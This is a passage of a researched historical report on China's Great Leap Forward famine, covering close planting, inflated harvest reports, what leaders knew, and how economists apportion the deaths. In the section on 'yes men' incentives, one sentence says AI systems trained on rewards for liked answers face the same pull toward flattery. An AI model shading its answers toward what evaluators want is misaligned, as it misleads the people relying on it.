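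Chinese officials already had a sensible procedure for avoiding this kind of mistake, which was to try a policy at one "point" and extend it to the wider "plane" if it succeeded. Schmalzer cites the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who traces the procedure partly to agricultural reformers of the 1910s and 1920s who tested new crops and techniques locally and spread the ones that worked. Heilmann argues that during the Great Leap Forward, political pressure turned the procedure into a way of imposing national models, whether or not they suited local conditions. The Sputnik fields looked like trials, but the people running them knew beforehand what result they had to get.

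Some scientists lent the campaign their authority. The best known is Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who had returned from the United States in 1955 and led China's missile research. In June 1958 he published a short article in *China Youth Daily* on how much grain a mu could yield. He assumed that plants could use 30 per cent of the sunlight falling on a field in a year, and that a fifth of what they made would be edible grain. He calculated a yield of over 40,000 jin per mu, more than 20 times the best harvests then reported, which were a little over 2,000 jin.

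Qian's figure of 30 per cent was far too high. Plant physiologists now estimate that crops such as rice and wheat can in theory use less than 5 per cent of the energy in sunlight, and real fields use about 1 per cent or less over a whole year. Replacing 30 with 1 reduces Qian's yield to about 1,300 jin per mu, or 10 tonnes per hectare, which is a very good annual harvest even today. Qian was calculating a distant limit and did not claim that anyone had reached it, but because his limit was at least six times too high, false reports of enormous harvests looked modest beside it. Mao's secretary Li Rui later recalled that Mao had cited a scientist's article to explain why he believed in such harvests.

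Farming specialists could hardly contradict him. In their August 1958 resolution on the people's communes, reprinted by Foreign Languages Press (2020), the party leaders declared that agriculture had leaped forward because the country had overcome "Right conservatism" and broken down "the old technical norms". A norm for sowing wheat summarized what had happened when people sowed more or less of it, but anyone who defended one was now close to defending a political crime.

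The same year, an article in the journal *Insect World* announced that Chinese entomology had "cast off the foreign formulas" and praised peasants in Guangxi for making an effective insecticide from local plants. Christine Ho and Sigrid Schmalzer, who quote the article in their introduction to *A Revolution Across Art and Science* (Hong Kong University Press, 2026), argue that historians should take the period's experiments in popular science seriously, despite the famine. There is no reason to doubt that peasants knew useful things about local plants, but officials listened to those who confirmed the policy and ignored those who said the rice was planted too densely.

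### Soviet theory or Chinese practice

Popular accounts usually blame the Soviet Union. Genetic Literacy Project's *How China engineered its agricultural revolution* (2026), for instance, calls close planting a "pseudoagronomic Soviet theory". It also confuses turning the soil with sowing when it describes deep ploughing as planting seed a metre below ground, a depth from which wheat seedlings could not emerge.

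The evidence for Soviet influence on close planting is fairly good. Lysenko claimed in 1947 that plants of the same species do not compete with each other, and he repeated this in his address of August 1948, which appeared in Chinese in 1949. Chinese agricultural colleges taught his biology as the only correct one between 1952 and 1956, so many of the young agronomists and officials of 1958 had learned it as students. Mao reportedly said that year that seeds grow better with company, a simple version of Lysenko's claim.

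Chinese farmers had their own experience of denser planting. In the early 1950s the government publicised model farmers such as Chen Yongkang, who grew rice near Shanghai in small, closely spaced clumps, and Qu Yaoli, who grew closely spaced cotton in Shanxi. Both got excellent yields. Chinese farming also traditionally used much labour on little land, and the leadership, short of machinery and chemical fertilizer, had good reason to look for gains from labour-intensive methods.

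The Great Leap Forward was also an attempt to get away from the Soviet model. According to Schmalzer, Mao had grown impatient with Soviet advisers and their fixed stages of development, and official propaganda valued *tu* (native and practical) over *yang* (foreign and professional). Jones and Poleman write that Soviet leaders disliked the communes from the start.

The Chinese techniques also did not closely match the Soviet ones. Lysenko sowed trees in clusters with open ground between them, whereas Chinese officials wanted the whole field densely planted. Terentii Maltsev, a farmer and experimenter east of the Urals whom Lysenko praised in the 1950s, advocated deep ploughing, but he loosened the soil without turning it over so that the poorer soil stayed at the bottom. Chinese peasants who dug up the subsoil with spades brought this poorer soil to the surface, which Maltsev had designed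 his ploughs to avoid.

Close planting was probably mostly Chinese in origin, but Lysenko's theory added a reason to think density had no upper limit. Officials trying to outdo neighbouring counties also had no obvious place to stop, whatever they believed about plants. Orders went far beyond anything the model farmers had done, and it is hard to tell how much of the excess came from Lysenko's theory and how much from the rivalry between counties.

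### Mao's letter of April 1959

Some of the best evidence that peasants objected comes from Mao. On 29 April 1959 he wrote to officials at every level from the province down to the production team, the smallest unit of a commune. He said that older and middle-aged people doubted that closer planting was always better, and he called the claim "incorrect". He blamed inexperienced young officials and "some higher level organizations" for insisting on it. The English text of the letter, *Intra Party Correspondence* (1959), comes from a collection compiled by Red Guards, the young militants of the later Cultural Revolution.

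Mao told each village to hold a meeting of the young, the middle-aged and the old to settle on a suitable planting density. He said production teams and groups should decide, because rigid orders from above were "not only useless, but also very harmful". Provincial committees could suggest a range for reference. He thought researchers should eventually work out standards that allowed for differences in climate, soil, fertilizer, water, seed and crop.

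This advice is sensible, and it contradicts Lysenko, because the best planting density depends on soil and water only if plants compete for water and nutrients. Mao also wrote that raising a field's yield from 300 catties (jin) per mu by 100 or 200 would be very good, and that talk of 800 or more was bragging. In the same letter he put off the plan to grow more grain on less land and told officials to sow as widely as possible for the next three years. Late in 1958, planners expecting enormous yields had ordered a cut in the area sown to autumn grain and looked forward to growing food on only a third of the land.

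But Mao did not mention in the letter that he had put close planting into the charter himself, and he told officials to keep carrying it out honestly. If Becker's figures for 1959 are right, many of them also kept planting rice too densely. The letter set no penalty for doing so, and an official who planted too thinly could still look like a rightist.

How much a village suffered depended partly on who ran it. Bramall argues from differences between Sichuan counties that local officials' responses to central policy were decisive, since some carried out every order and others ignored or evaded what they could. Schmalzer notes that party slogans about self-reliance and local experiment gave people some protection against unsuitable models, because it was awkward to punish a village for being self-reliant. Few villages seem to have managed to protect themselves this way during the Great Leap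 Forward, when officials imposed the models most rigidly.

In August 1959 the party leadership denounced officials who had called the communes a mess as "rightist opportunists", and after the autumn harvest it began a new production drive. Jones and Poleman write that leaders told peasants they did not need to plough as deeply as in 1958, but that intensive methods in general came back and lasted until the summer of 1960. By then Mao had already written something close to the truth about planting density. Correcting the belief at the top was evidently not enough while the party still demanded rapid increases and punished people for doubting them. But a leader who really wanted villages to choose their own densities could have pressed the point harder than Mao did.

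In September 1960 China's minister of agriculture wrote that plants and animals, unlike industrial products, are alive, and that people could not yet fully control or understand what makes them grow. In November and December, with the harvest failing and famine already widespread, the government abandoned the intensive methods and let production teams return to traditional farming.

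## False harvest reports and what Beijing knew, 1958–1961

In the autumn of 1958, Mao and his senior colleagues worried about what to do with too much grain. The real harvest was about 200 million tonnes, slightly more than the year before, and people in some districts were already starving. Officials had more than doubled the figure as they passed it up to the capital. Planners used the inflated total to decide how much land to sow, how much grain to take from the peasants and how much to export. It is hard to say how far the leaders believed the total, because they had also received reports of hunger.

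### A summer of records

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, trace the contest to report the largest harvest to a commune in Henan. On 8 June 1958, its officials claimed a record wheat harvest, and other places soon claimed more. Officials reported yields in jin per mu, and one jin per mu is 7.5 kilograms per hectare.

| Date (1958) | Crop | Place | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
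|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat | Henan | 2,015 | 15.1 |
| 11 June | Wheat | not given | 2,394 | 18.0 |
| 18 June | Wheat | Hubei | 4,353 | 32.6 |
| 30 June | Wheat | Hebei | 5,103 | 38.3 |
| 12 July | Rice | Fujian | 3,275 | 24.6 |
| 5 September | Rice | Guangdong | 60,437 | 453.3 |
| 22 September | Wheat | Qinghai | 8,585 | 64.4 |

China's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. The first claim in the table happens to match the yield Lysenko had promised Stalin from branching wheat. The Guangdong claim comes to 45 kilograms of rice per square metre, enough to cover the field in loose grain about 7 centimetres deep. It was 50% above the theoretical limit Qian Xuesen had published in June, which was itself far too high.

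### How the total doubled on its way up

Each province also reported a total harvest to Beijing. Fan and colleagues compare these totals with the figures that statisticians recalculated after the famine. All 22 provinces for which they have data exaggerated their harvests, by 13 to 308 per cent.

| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Real (million tonnes) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
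| Gansu | 10.0 | 3.4 | 195% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 169% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 103% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |
| All 22 provinces | 417.4 | 185.7 | 125% |

Four provinces with quite different harvests reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes (45 billion jin). Sichuan and Hunan each reported exactly twice that, and Shandong reported a round 100 billion jin. Weighing the grain was unlikely to produce such numbers, so officials were probably copying a target or each other.

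Modest exaggerations at each level of government could produce these totals. If the brigade, commune, county, prefecture and province each add a fifth to the figure they receive, the province reports about 2.5 times the real harvest (1.2⁵). Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan, explained in 1959 how officials learned to inflate their figures. When they submitted them, their superiors replied that the figures were not final. After several rounds, the officials understood that their superiors wanted bigger ones.

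The national statistical bureau could not check the totals because it had no field offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their party leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later. The state had closed the private grain markets, so planners could not watch for rising prices either.

The leaders knew that the reports were inflated. At meetings in Wuchang late in 1958, some officials put the harvest at more than 500 million tonnes. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and estimated 425 million, with a guaranteed minimum of 375 million, which the government published. That was 25 per cent below 500 million, but an accurate figure required a cut of 60 per cent. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, said at the time that a low figure would be safer, since the government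 could easily raise it later but would be in trouble if it had claimed too much.

### What planners did with the surplus

The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. False harvest reports cannot explain much of the first drop, because farmers had sown most of the 1958 crop before the record claims began. They probably explain much of the second, since Mao proposed in 1958 that farms rest some land, and officials carried this out the next year. At the 1958 yield, the 12 million hectares lost in 1959 would have produced about 19 million tonnes, while the harvest fell by about 30 million. The actual loss from resting land was probably smaller, because farms presumably gave up their worst land first and some fields would have gone unsown anyway for lack of workers. About 41 million people had left farming in 1958, many of them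 to make steel, and the reported harvests made it seem that farms could spare them.

Procurement rose by at least a tenth in 1959. From 1955 to 1957 the state had set each area's deliveries according to its normal yield in past years. In 1958 it began to base them on the harvest officials expected in the coming year, so an exaggerated forecast led directly to a larger delivery. Bernstein (2013), reviewing *The Great Famine in China, 1958–1962*, a collection of party documents edited by Zhou Xun, writes that the state took 39.7 per cent of the grain crop in 1959–60, a record.

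In March 1959 Mao said that peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the harvest. The state took 39.7 per cent of a real harvest of about 170 million tonnes, or about 67 million tonnes. That would have been only 18 per cent of 375 million tonnes, the harvest the government had claimed for 1958. In August 1959 the party cut its 1958 figure to 250 million tonnes, but 67 million tonnes was still 27 per cent of that, below Mao's limit.

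China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, more than twice the 1957 level and the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. At 250 kilograms per person, that grain would have fed over 16 million people for a year. China still exported about 2.7 million tonnes net in 1960, while its granaries held 16.5 million tonnes.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

The economist Canice Prendergast described the underlying problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A firm wants a worker to find something out but cannot check the answer directly, so the supervisor compares the worker's report with his own opinion and pays more when the two are close. This encourages the worker to do some research, because an accurate answer will often be close to what a competent supervisor thinks. But if the worker has some idea of the supervisor's opinion, he can also earn more by leaning towards it.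 AI systems face a similar incentive when they are trained with rewards for answers people like.

Suppose that a county official measures a field at 200 jin per mu and will be judged by how close his report comes to his boss's opinion. If he has no idea what the boss thinks, his best guess is 200, and he reports the truth. Then he hears that the boss expects about 600. If he considers his own measurement and the rumour equally good guides to the boss's opinion, his best report is halfway between them:

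report = (200 + 600) / 2 = 400

A boss who understands this can work backwards by doubling the report and subtracting the 600 he thinks the official heard, which gives 200. But he does not know exactly what the official heard.

| Official heard | Official reports | Boss works out |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 100 |
| 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 700 | 450 | 300 |

The supervisor in Prendergast's theory loses much of the information in the official's measurement. But as Fan and colleagues explain, he allows for flattery, so it does not bias his decisions in one direction. Mao's government also allowed for flattery, but much too little, which Fan and colleagues attribute to Mao's wishful thinking.

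The theory also does not explain why the records kept rising. Under it, a boss who expected 600 and believed the report of 400 would lower his estimate, which after several rounds would be close to 200. In 1958 officials competed to beat their neighbours' figures, and Mao rewarded enthusiasm as well as agreement. He promoted Ke Qingshi, the party leader in Shanghai and a strong supporter. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, and the first record wheat claim came from Henan in the same year.

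Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply to Prendergast that a well-designed contract can make a worker both do the research and report it truthfully. That may be so in a firm, but a Chinese official in 1958 could lose his career or his freedom for reporting an unwelcome number, and a bonus for honesty would have had to outweigh that risk. Wishful thinking among the top leaders may have spread in a different way. In Bénabou's *Groupthink*, people choose whether to face bad news, and denial is contagious when it harms others. When colleagues' delusions make a person's future worse, the truth becomes more painful to face, which gives that person more reason to share the delusions.

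### A test of who knew

Fan and colleagues try to infer what officials knew from how they distributed grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent out or received. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to hungry villages. If both levels knew about a famine, the worst-hit provinces should have sent out less grain and sold more back.

Using data on Chinese provinces from 1954 to 1966, Fan and colleagues measure how far each province's yearly transfers and resales differed from their 1955–57 average. They then estimate for each year how these differences varied with the severity of the famine, controlling for population, urban share, procurement, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces. Because famine statistics are unreliable, they measure severity in four ways: the fall in grain output, the excess death rate, the shortfall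 in the 1990 census of people born in the famine years, and child deaths recorded in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women.

The table shows their estimates for the output-based measure, in tonnes of grain per 100 tonnes of shortfall in a province's harvest.

| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
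| 1958 | −3 (could be chance) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (could be chance) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (could be chance) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, Beijing took less grain from provinces with poor harvests. It did not do this in 1959 or 1960, and resumed only in 1961. Provincial officials were already selling grain back in 1959, a finding that also holds for the other three measures of severity. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine roughly two years before the central government did. The vice-premier Li Xiannian later said that local officials had often used stored grain without telling Beijing.

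The results for the provinces are fairly convincing, though they give the officials little credit. In 1959 the officials sold back 15 tonnes for every 100 lost, less than after the floods, and kept reporting good harvests.

The conclusion about Beijing is much weaker, because it assumes that leaders who knew of a famine would have acted. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not have accepted millions of peasant deaths, since peasants were the party's main supporters and famines had brought down dynasties. But the test cannot distinguish leaders who didn't know people were starving from leaders who knew and still put factories, exports and their own reputations first.

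The rules also changed in 1958, when Beijing began fixing each province's transfers using 1957 as the base. Transfers might therefore have stopped responding to bad harvests even if the planners had been well informed, and the estimates do show the response disappearing that year. This would fit the argument of Meng and colleagues that rigid procurement was to blame. Nancy Qian, one of those colleagues, writes in Broadstreet's *A Tale of Two Famines* that planners had raised quotas every year until villages had no reserves, and that they "knowingly risked the lives of the people".

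Fan and colleagues also find that the provinces with the highest death rates sent out more grain than usual in 1959. This doesn't show that Beijing was ignorant, because taking grain from a province causes deaths there and would produce the same pattern whatever Beijing knew.

### What leaders had been told

Party documents show that the leaders had received specific warnings. On 25 April 1958, before any of the record harvest claims, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports on food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in Gansu, 795 people had died since December. Gansu's leaders later reported a 1958 harvest nearly three times its real size. In April 1959 officials still counted the province as having a surplus, but by June it needed emergency grain.

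Bernstein notes that Mao expressed concern in October 1958 about 40,000 deaths from starvation in Yunnan. According to Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Mao condemned the overwork and hunger in the villages that autumn and recognised that officials were driving peasants so hard because they feared being called rightists.

In March 1959, Mao told a party conference in Shanghai that when food was short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks he was exaggerating for effect, as he often did, and points out that Mao worried soon afterwards about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Whatever he meant, officials took the remark to mean that collecting grain came before feeding villagers, and some later used similar words to excuse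 deaths in their own districts.

By spring 1959, Mao knew that the harvest figures were too high and that people had starved in several provinces. He had some reason to think the worst was over, because he had told officials to moderate their demands. In April he also wrote a sensible letter about planting density.

### Lushan

The party's leaders met in July 1959 at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. Peng Dehuai had toured his home province of Hunan the previous winter and doubted the grain figures. At one exhibition of local production he found that officials had swapped the yields for 1957 and 1958 to make a fall look like a rise. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter.

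Peng praised the Great Leap Forward at length before he criticised it. He wrote that officials had overestimated the harvest, so everyone had thought the food problem solved and turned to industry. He complained that exaggeration had made it hard for leaders to learn the real situation, and that officials had spread some techniques before anyone had tested them. But he also wrote that the grain harvest had certainly grown by 30 per cent in 1958, when the real increase was a few per cent. Peng's letter mentions that some people did not have enough to eat, but it does not mention a famine, although Time's *No Dissent* describes him and his supporters as warning that one was looming.

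Mao had the letter copied and distributed, and on 23 July he attacked it before the whole meeting. In *Speech at the Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959), he takes main responsibility for the failed steel campaign, admits that the planners had stopped planning, and tells his listeners they may contradict him. He then warns that the critics are only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He scolds a team from the Academy of Sciences for reporting that communal canteens had no merit. He also says a newspaper that printed only bad news would bring down the state within a week.

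In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and three others as an anti-party clique, and Peng lost his post as defence minister. One of the others was Zhou Xiaozhou, the Hunan secretary who had described how officials invented their figures.

Mao heard from Peng Dehuai, a senior colleague, that the harvest reports were false, and he punished Peng for saying so. This is the strongest objection to treating Beijing's ignorance as an accident of bureaucracy. But Mao could not have learned from Peng's letter how many people would die, since most of the deaths came later. Lushan did most of its damage by showing officials throughout the country that they would be punished for writing similar letters.

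### The hunt for hidden grain

After Lushan the party revived the Great Leap Forward and labelled about 3.65 million officials rightists. In 1961 it admitted that 70 per cent of these labels were wrong. Bernstein takes this as a sign that many officials had refused to join in the violence or had resisted it in other ways.

If a county had reported twice its real harvest and could not deliver its quota, its leaders had to admit they had lied or claim that peasants were hiding the rest. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, officials tortured village accountants and brigade leaders, and then villagers, to find the supposedly hidden grain. A commune secretary there announced that any official who did not take part in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the people in that commune died.

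Local leaders also opened or held back letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders, and Zhou Xun's collection includes six such cases. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, and some villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post theirs.

In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where 1.05 million people, about 14 per cent of the population, had died of hunger and violence. Bernstein writes that it shocked him deeply. Mao blamed class enemies among the local officials, but he also sent colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. After years of punishing people who reported bad news, he evidently did not trust the normal channels. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent weeks in his native Hunan in early 1961 and discovered how false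 the figures were.

The government then lowered procurement, sent millions of workers back to the farms and imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961. By the estimates of Fan and colleagues, excess deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, although villagers had less grain left per head on average than in 1960. Deaths may have fallen partly because the weakest people had already died. But the government could have taken most of these measures in the autumn of 1959, when it was instead exporting grain and campaigning against rightists.

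## How many famine deaths were due to bad agronomy and how many to procurement

After the 1959 harvest, Chinese villages had about 43 million tonnes less grain than after the 1957 harvest, because the harvest was 25 million tonnes smaller and the state took 18 million tonnes more. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001) compiled these figures from official data. These figures somewhat overstate what villages lost to the state, because it sold part of the grain back.

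Taken at face value, the smaller harvest accounts for nearly three-fifths of the loss and procurement for the rest. But other things besides close planting and deep ploughing could have reduced the harvest, and a loss of this size need not have killed as many people as it did. Economists have mostly studied the two problems separately.

### How many people died

Meng and colleagues cite estimates of the death toll ranging from 16.5 million (the demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter, 2010). Bramall gives about 30 million as the conventional figure.

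Nobody has a full list of the dead, so researchers usually estimate how many more people died than would have died in normal years:

excess deaths = population × (death rate − normal death rate)

Kasahara and Li (2017), in *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, use a range of 16.5 to 30 million famine deaths. An earlier draft gives official death rates of 11.98 per thousand in 1958 and 25.43 in 1960. For a population of about 650 million, the difference comes to 8.7 million extra deaths in 1960 alone.

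The result depends heavily on the death rate assumed to be normal. Lowering that rate by one per thousand adds about 2 million excess deaths over three years. The year 1958 is a doubtful baseline because the famine had already begun in some places, including Sichuan, where the death rate doubled that year.

A 1982 fertility survey showed that officials also missed deaths, particularly those of infants. If they recorded only three in four deaths throughout, every death rate would be a third higher, and excess deaths in 1960 would total 11.6 million. The total would be higher still if they missed a larger share during the famine than before.

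Missing births also complicate the calculation. Kasahara and Li estimate that the famine prevented or postponed 30 to 33 million births. Some of those children would have died in infancy even in good years. If one in eight had, a researcher who includes them among the normal deaths gets a famine toll about 4 million lower.

The highest estimates rest partly on party archives, which Dikötter trusts because officials had nothing to gain by reporting extra deaths. Bramall replies that they could gain a lower grain quota. He also traces the figure of 45 million to Chen Yizi, who collected his data in the early 1980s for a team whose task was to discredit Mao's government. Bramall, who wrote *In Praise of Maoist Economic Planning*, is not neutral either. But his objection about quotas is fair, and the toll will probably never be settled.

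Economists who study the causes of the famine usually report shares of the deaths, so the number of deaths attributed to each cause depends on the estimated total. A third of the deaths could mean 5.5 million people or 15 million.

### Less land in 1959, lower yields in 1960

A harvest is the area sown multiplied by the yield per hectare. The table uses the official figures that An and colleagues compiled, with yields calculated from them.

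| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Area sown with grain (million hectares) | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Area compared with 1957 | Yield compared with 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 134 | 1.46 | | |
| 1958 | 200 | 128 | 1.56 | −4% | +7% |
| 1959 | 170 | 116 | 1.47 | −13% | +1% |
| 1960 | 143 | 122 | 1.17 | −9% | −19% |
| 1961 | 148 | 121 | 1.22 | −10% | −16% |
| 1962 | 160 | 122 | 1.31 | −9% | −10% |

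The smaller sown area, mainly a result of false harvest reports and the shortage of workers, accounts for the whole fall in output between 1957 and 1959. In 1960 farms sowed 6 million hectares more than the year before but harvested 27 million tonnes less. Between 1957 and 1960, lower yields account for about 70 per cent of the fall in output and the smaller area for about 30 per cent.

These figures are not very reliable. China stopped publishing production statistics after 1959, as Onoue points out in *Chinese Agriculture in the Second Five-Year Plan Period*, and officials released the series decades later. Bramall uses a slightly different series, in which output was lowest in 1961, at 137 million tonnes. An and colleagues estimate from the relation between inputs and output that the 1958 figure is still about 6 per cent too high. Correcting it would lower that year's yield to about 1.47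 tonnes, making yields almost identical in 1957, 1958 and 1959.

The 1959 harvest was the first grown entirely under the 1958 planting orders. Yields did not fall sharply that year, though they should have if close planting and deep ploughing had ruined crops across the country. They collapsed in 1960, when the weather was worse and many of the people sowing and harvesting were starving.

But the planting methods could still have done harm even though the yield held steady. Farms had probably given up their worst land and were using more fertilizer and manure, and either change could have hidden a loss from crowding. The official yield also does not subtract the extra seed used in dense sowing.

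Death rates were highest in the spring of 1960, when villagers were living on what remained of the 1959 harvest. The collapse in yields later that year came too late to cause most of those deaths, though it prolonged the hunger into 1961.

### What made the harvests fall

An and colleagues estimated how much grain each province should have produced from what went into its fields. They used provincial records for 1954–77 and, in 1999, surveyed archives and local agricultural experts about the weather and the organisation of farming. The main version of their estimate, based on 17 provinces, is approximately

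log Q = 0.43 log A + 0.36 log L + 0.12 log K + 0.02 log M + 0.41 log h + other factors

Here Q is grain output, A is sown area, L is the number of farm workers, K is machinery and draft animals, M is fertilizer, and h is the workers' physical strength. The other factors include weather, irrigation, steel production and communal kitchens. Steel production is a proxy for the workers whom officials moved from the fields to tend furnaces and dig reservoirs.

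Nobody measured the peasants' strength, so An and colleagues inferred it from the grain that villages had kept per head after the last two harvests, with the earlier one counting for 0.29 as much as the later. Nationally, villagers kept 256 kilograms in 1955 and 284 in 1956, which gives a strength of 358 for the crop of 1957. They kept 268 kilograms in 1958 and 193 in 1959, which gives 271 for the crop of 1960. Raising the ratio to the power 0.41 gives

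(271 / 358)^0.41 ≈ 0.89

so hunger alone would have reduced the 1960 harvest by about 11 per cent. Procurement in 1959 therefore helped to cause the poor harvest of 1960.

An and colleagues did this for every factor and divided up the fall in output between 1957 and 1960.

| Factor | Share of the fall in output, 1957–60 |
|---|---|
| Excess procurement, through hunger | 51.7% |
| Land, labour and animals diverted from grain | 28.6% |
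| Communal kitchens and other radical policies | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| More fertilizer and irrigation | −15.8% |

The negative share means that fertilizer and irrigation kept output from falling further. Excess procurement and diverted resources together account for about 80 per cent. *The great leap forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), the version published in a journal four years later, puts the same two causes at 61 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for weather and everything else. The difference shows how much the result depends on the details of the method, but in both versions the two causes account for most of the fall in output.

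An and colleagues also built a simple model of why a government would do this. A planner wants to maximize industrial output and needs grain to feed factory workers. In one simulation, he believes that collective farms have raised productivity by 40 per cent, when it has really fallen by 5 per cent. He moves farm workers into industry and raises procurement, the peasants go hungry, and the next harvest is the worst of all. A planner who suddenly cares less about the future makes a similar mistake even if he knows how productive the farms are. The damage is much greater when he is both impatient and wrong about productivity. The simulation shows only that this explanation is internally consistent, since An and colleagues chose the 40 per cent figure themselves.

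### Weather and the right to leave

The Chinese government long blamed the weather for the famine, and under Mao the official verdict was that it was seven parts natural and three parts man-made. The economist Y. Y. Kueh compared the harvests with weather records and found that bad weather explained barely 20 per cent of the fall in output in 1960 and 1961. Equally bad weather in earlier years had done far less damage.

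Bramall thought that provincial averages might hide local disasters, because floods in western Sichuan and drought in the east cancelled out. So he built an index of summer drought from five weather stations, and found that drought explained about 20 per cent of Sichuan's fall in output in 1959, 11 per cent in 1960 and 9 per cent in 1961.

Fuling district was an exception, since drought caused more than half of its loss in 1959. But the drought did so much damage only because officials had already made farmers give up their winter-flooded fields.

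The economist Justin Lin proposed a different explanation in 1990. On a farm that shares its income equally among 100 households, a family whose extra work produces 10 kilograms of grain receives a tenth of a kilogram. Lin argued that people in voluntary cooperatives still worked hard because hard-working families could threaten to leave if others were lazy. In his account, the communes of 1958 removed that threat by making membership compulsory, and people worked less.

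An and colleagues asked provincial experts when compulsory membership of collectives became official policy. Without accounting for the peasants' food supply, they estimated that losing the right to leave reduced output by about 6 per cent. When they accounted for food supply and steel production, the estimate fell to under 3 per cent and was not statistically significant. They suspect that their data understate the effect, since the data begin after most of collectivization was under way. Clément (2012), in *Food availability, food entitlements, and radicalism during the Chinese great leap forward*, found a significant effect using a method that handles measurement errors better.

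The timing is a problem for Lin's explanation. According to the survey, 60 per cent of the provinces had already ended the right to leave collectives by 1957, a good year. Farmers did not regain that right until the late 1970s, but yields had passed their 1957 level by 1965. Much greater fertilizer use helped raise yields, so Lin could still be right that compulsion made Chinese farming less productive for two decades, but compulsion is a much weaker explanation for a sudden collapse followed by a recovery.

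### Why so many starved on the grain that was left

A smaller harvest does not have to kill people if everyone eats a little less, but food in China was divided very unevenly, especially between town and country. In Sichuan in 1959, according to Bramall, 350 kilograms of processed grain per head were available in the towns and 133 in the villages. The death rate that year was 21 per thousand in the towns and 49 in the countryside. Yang (2008), in *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, reviewed the research and named this urban bias as one of the famine's two main causes, along with the fall in grain output.

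Meng and colleagues found that villages also had very unequal amounts of grain. On average, the grain left in the countryside after procurement was almost three times what was needed to prevent mass deaths, allowing for the ages of the population, so inequality between places must have caused the deaths.

Meng and colleagues then compared provinces and found that during the famine, but in no other years, more people died where farms produced more grain per head. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern in county data using a measure that Fan and colleagues used for provinces, the shortfall in the 1990 census of people born in the famine years. The shortfall was larger in counties with better conditions for growing grain.

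Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set quotas. It fixed them in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive areas. Suppose, using invented figures, that two districts have equal populations and the state intends to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain.

| Kilograms per head | Fertile district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 200 | 50 |
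| Actual harvest, 20% below expectations | 320 | 200 |
| Left to eat | 120 | 150 |

People in the fertile district end up hungrier because the same percentage loss means they lose more kilograms. If deaths rise sharply below 130 kilograms, only the fertile district has a famine. The state could have taken the same total amount of grain and left everyone with 135 kilograms by adjusting the quotas after the harvest.

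Meng and colleagues tested this by estimating the gap between each province's expected and actual production. Death rates were higher where the gap was larger, even among provinces that had followed Great Leap policies equally closely. By a rough calculation, inflexible quotas account for 32–43 per cent of the deaths.

Bramall disputes this result. Across 84 counties in Sichuan, he found that deaths were higher where there was more grain per head, but the relation disappeared when he excluded five remote Himalayan counties with poor land and few deaths. He also points out that Sichuan, Anhui and Henan, three of the worst-hit provinces, were poor. However, Kasahara and Li found support for Meng and colleagues in county records from across China. During the Great Leap Forward, quotas depended on harvests two years earlier and hardly at all on the current one. Kasahara and Li estimate that excess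 deaths in 1960 would have been 29 per cent lower if the state had set quotas by its 1957 rules.

Other evidence also weakens the claim that villagers had three times the food they needed. Bramall puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms of processed grain a head, including seed and animal feed, and villagers in Sichuan had far less. His standard is what a farming village needs to keep going, while Meng and colleagues use the minimum needed to prevent mass deaths. Kasahara and Li found that death rates rose steeply in counties where people averaged less than 1,800 calories a day. Since that is well above starvation level, food was probably also divided unequally within counties. Inequality and a real shortage seem to have combined to cause deaths, and Clément likewise concludes that both food supply and access mattered.

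### Careers, exports and yield targets

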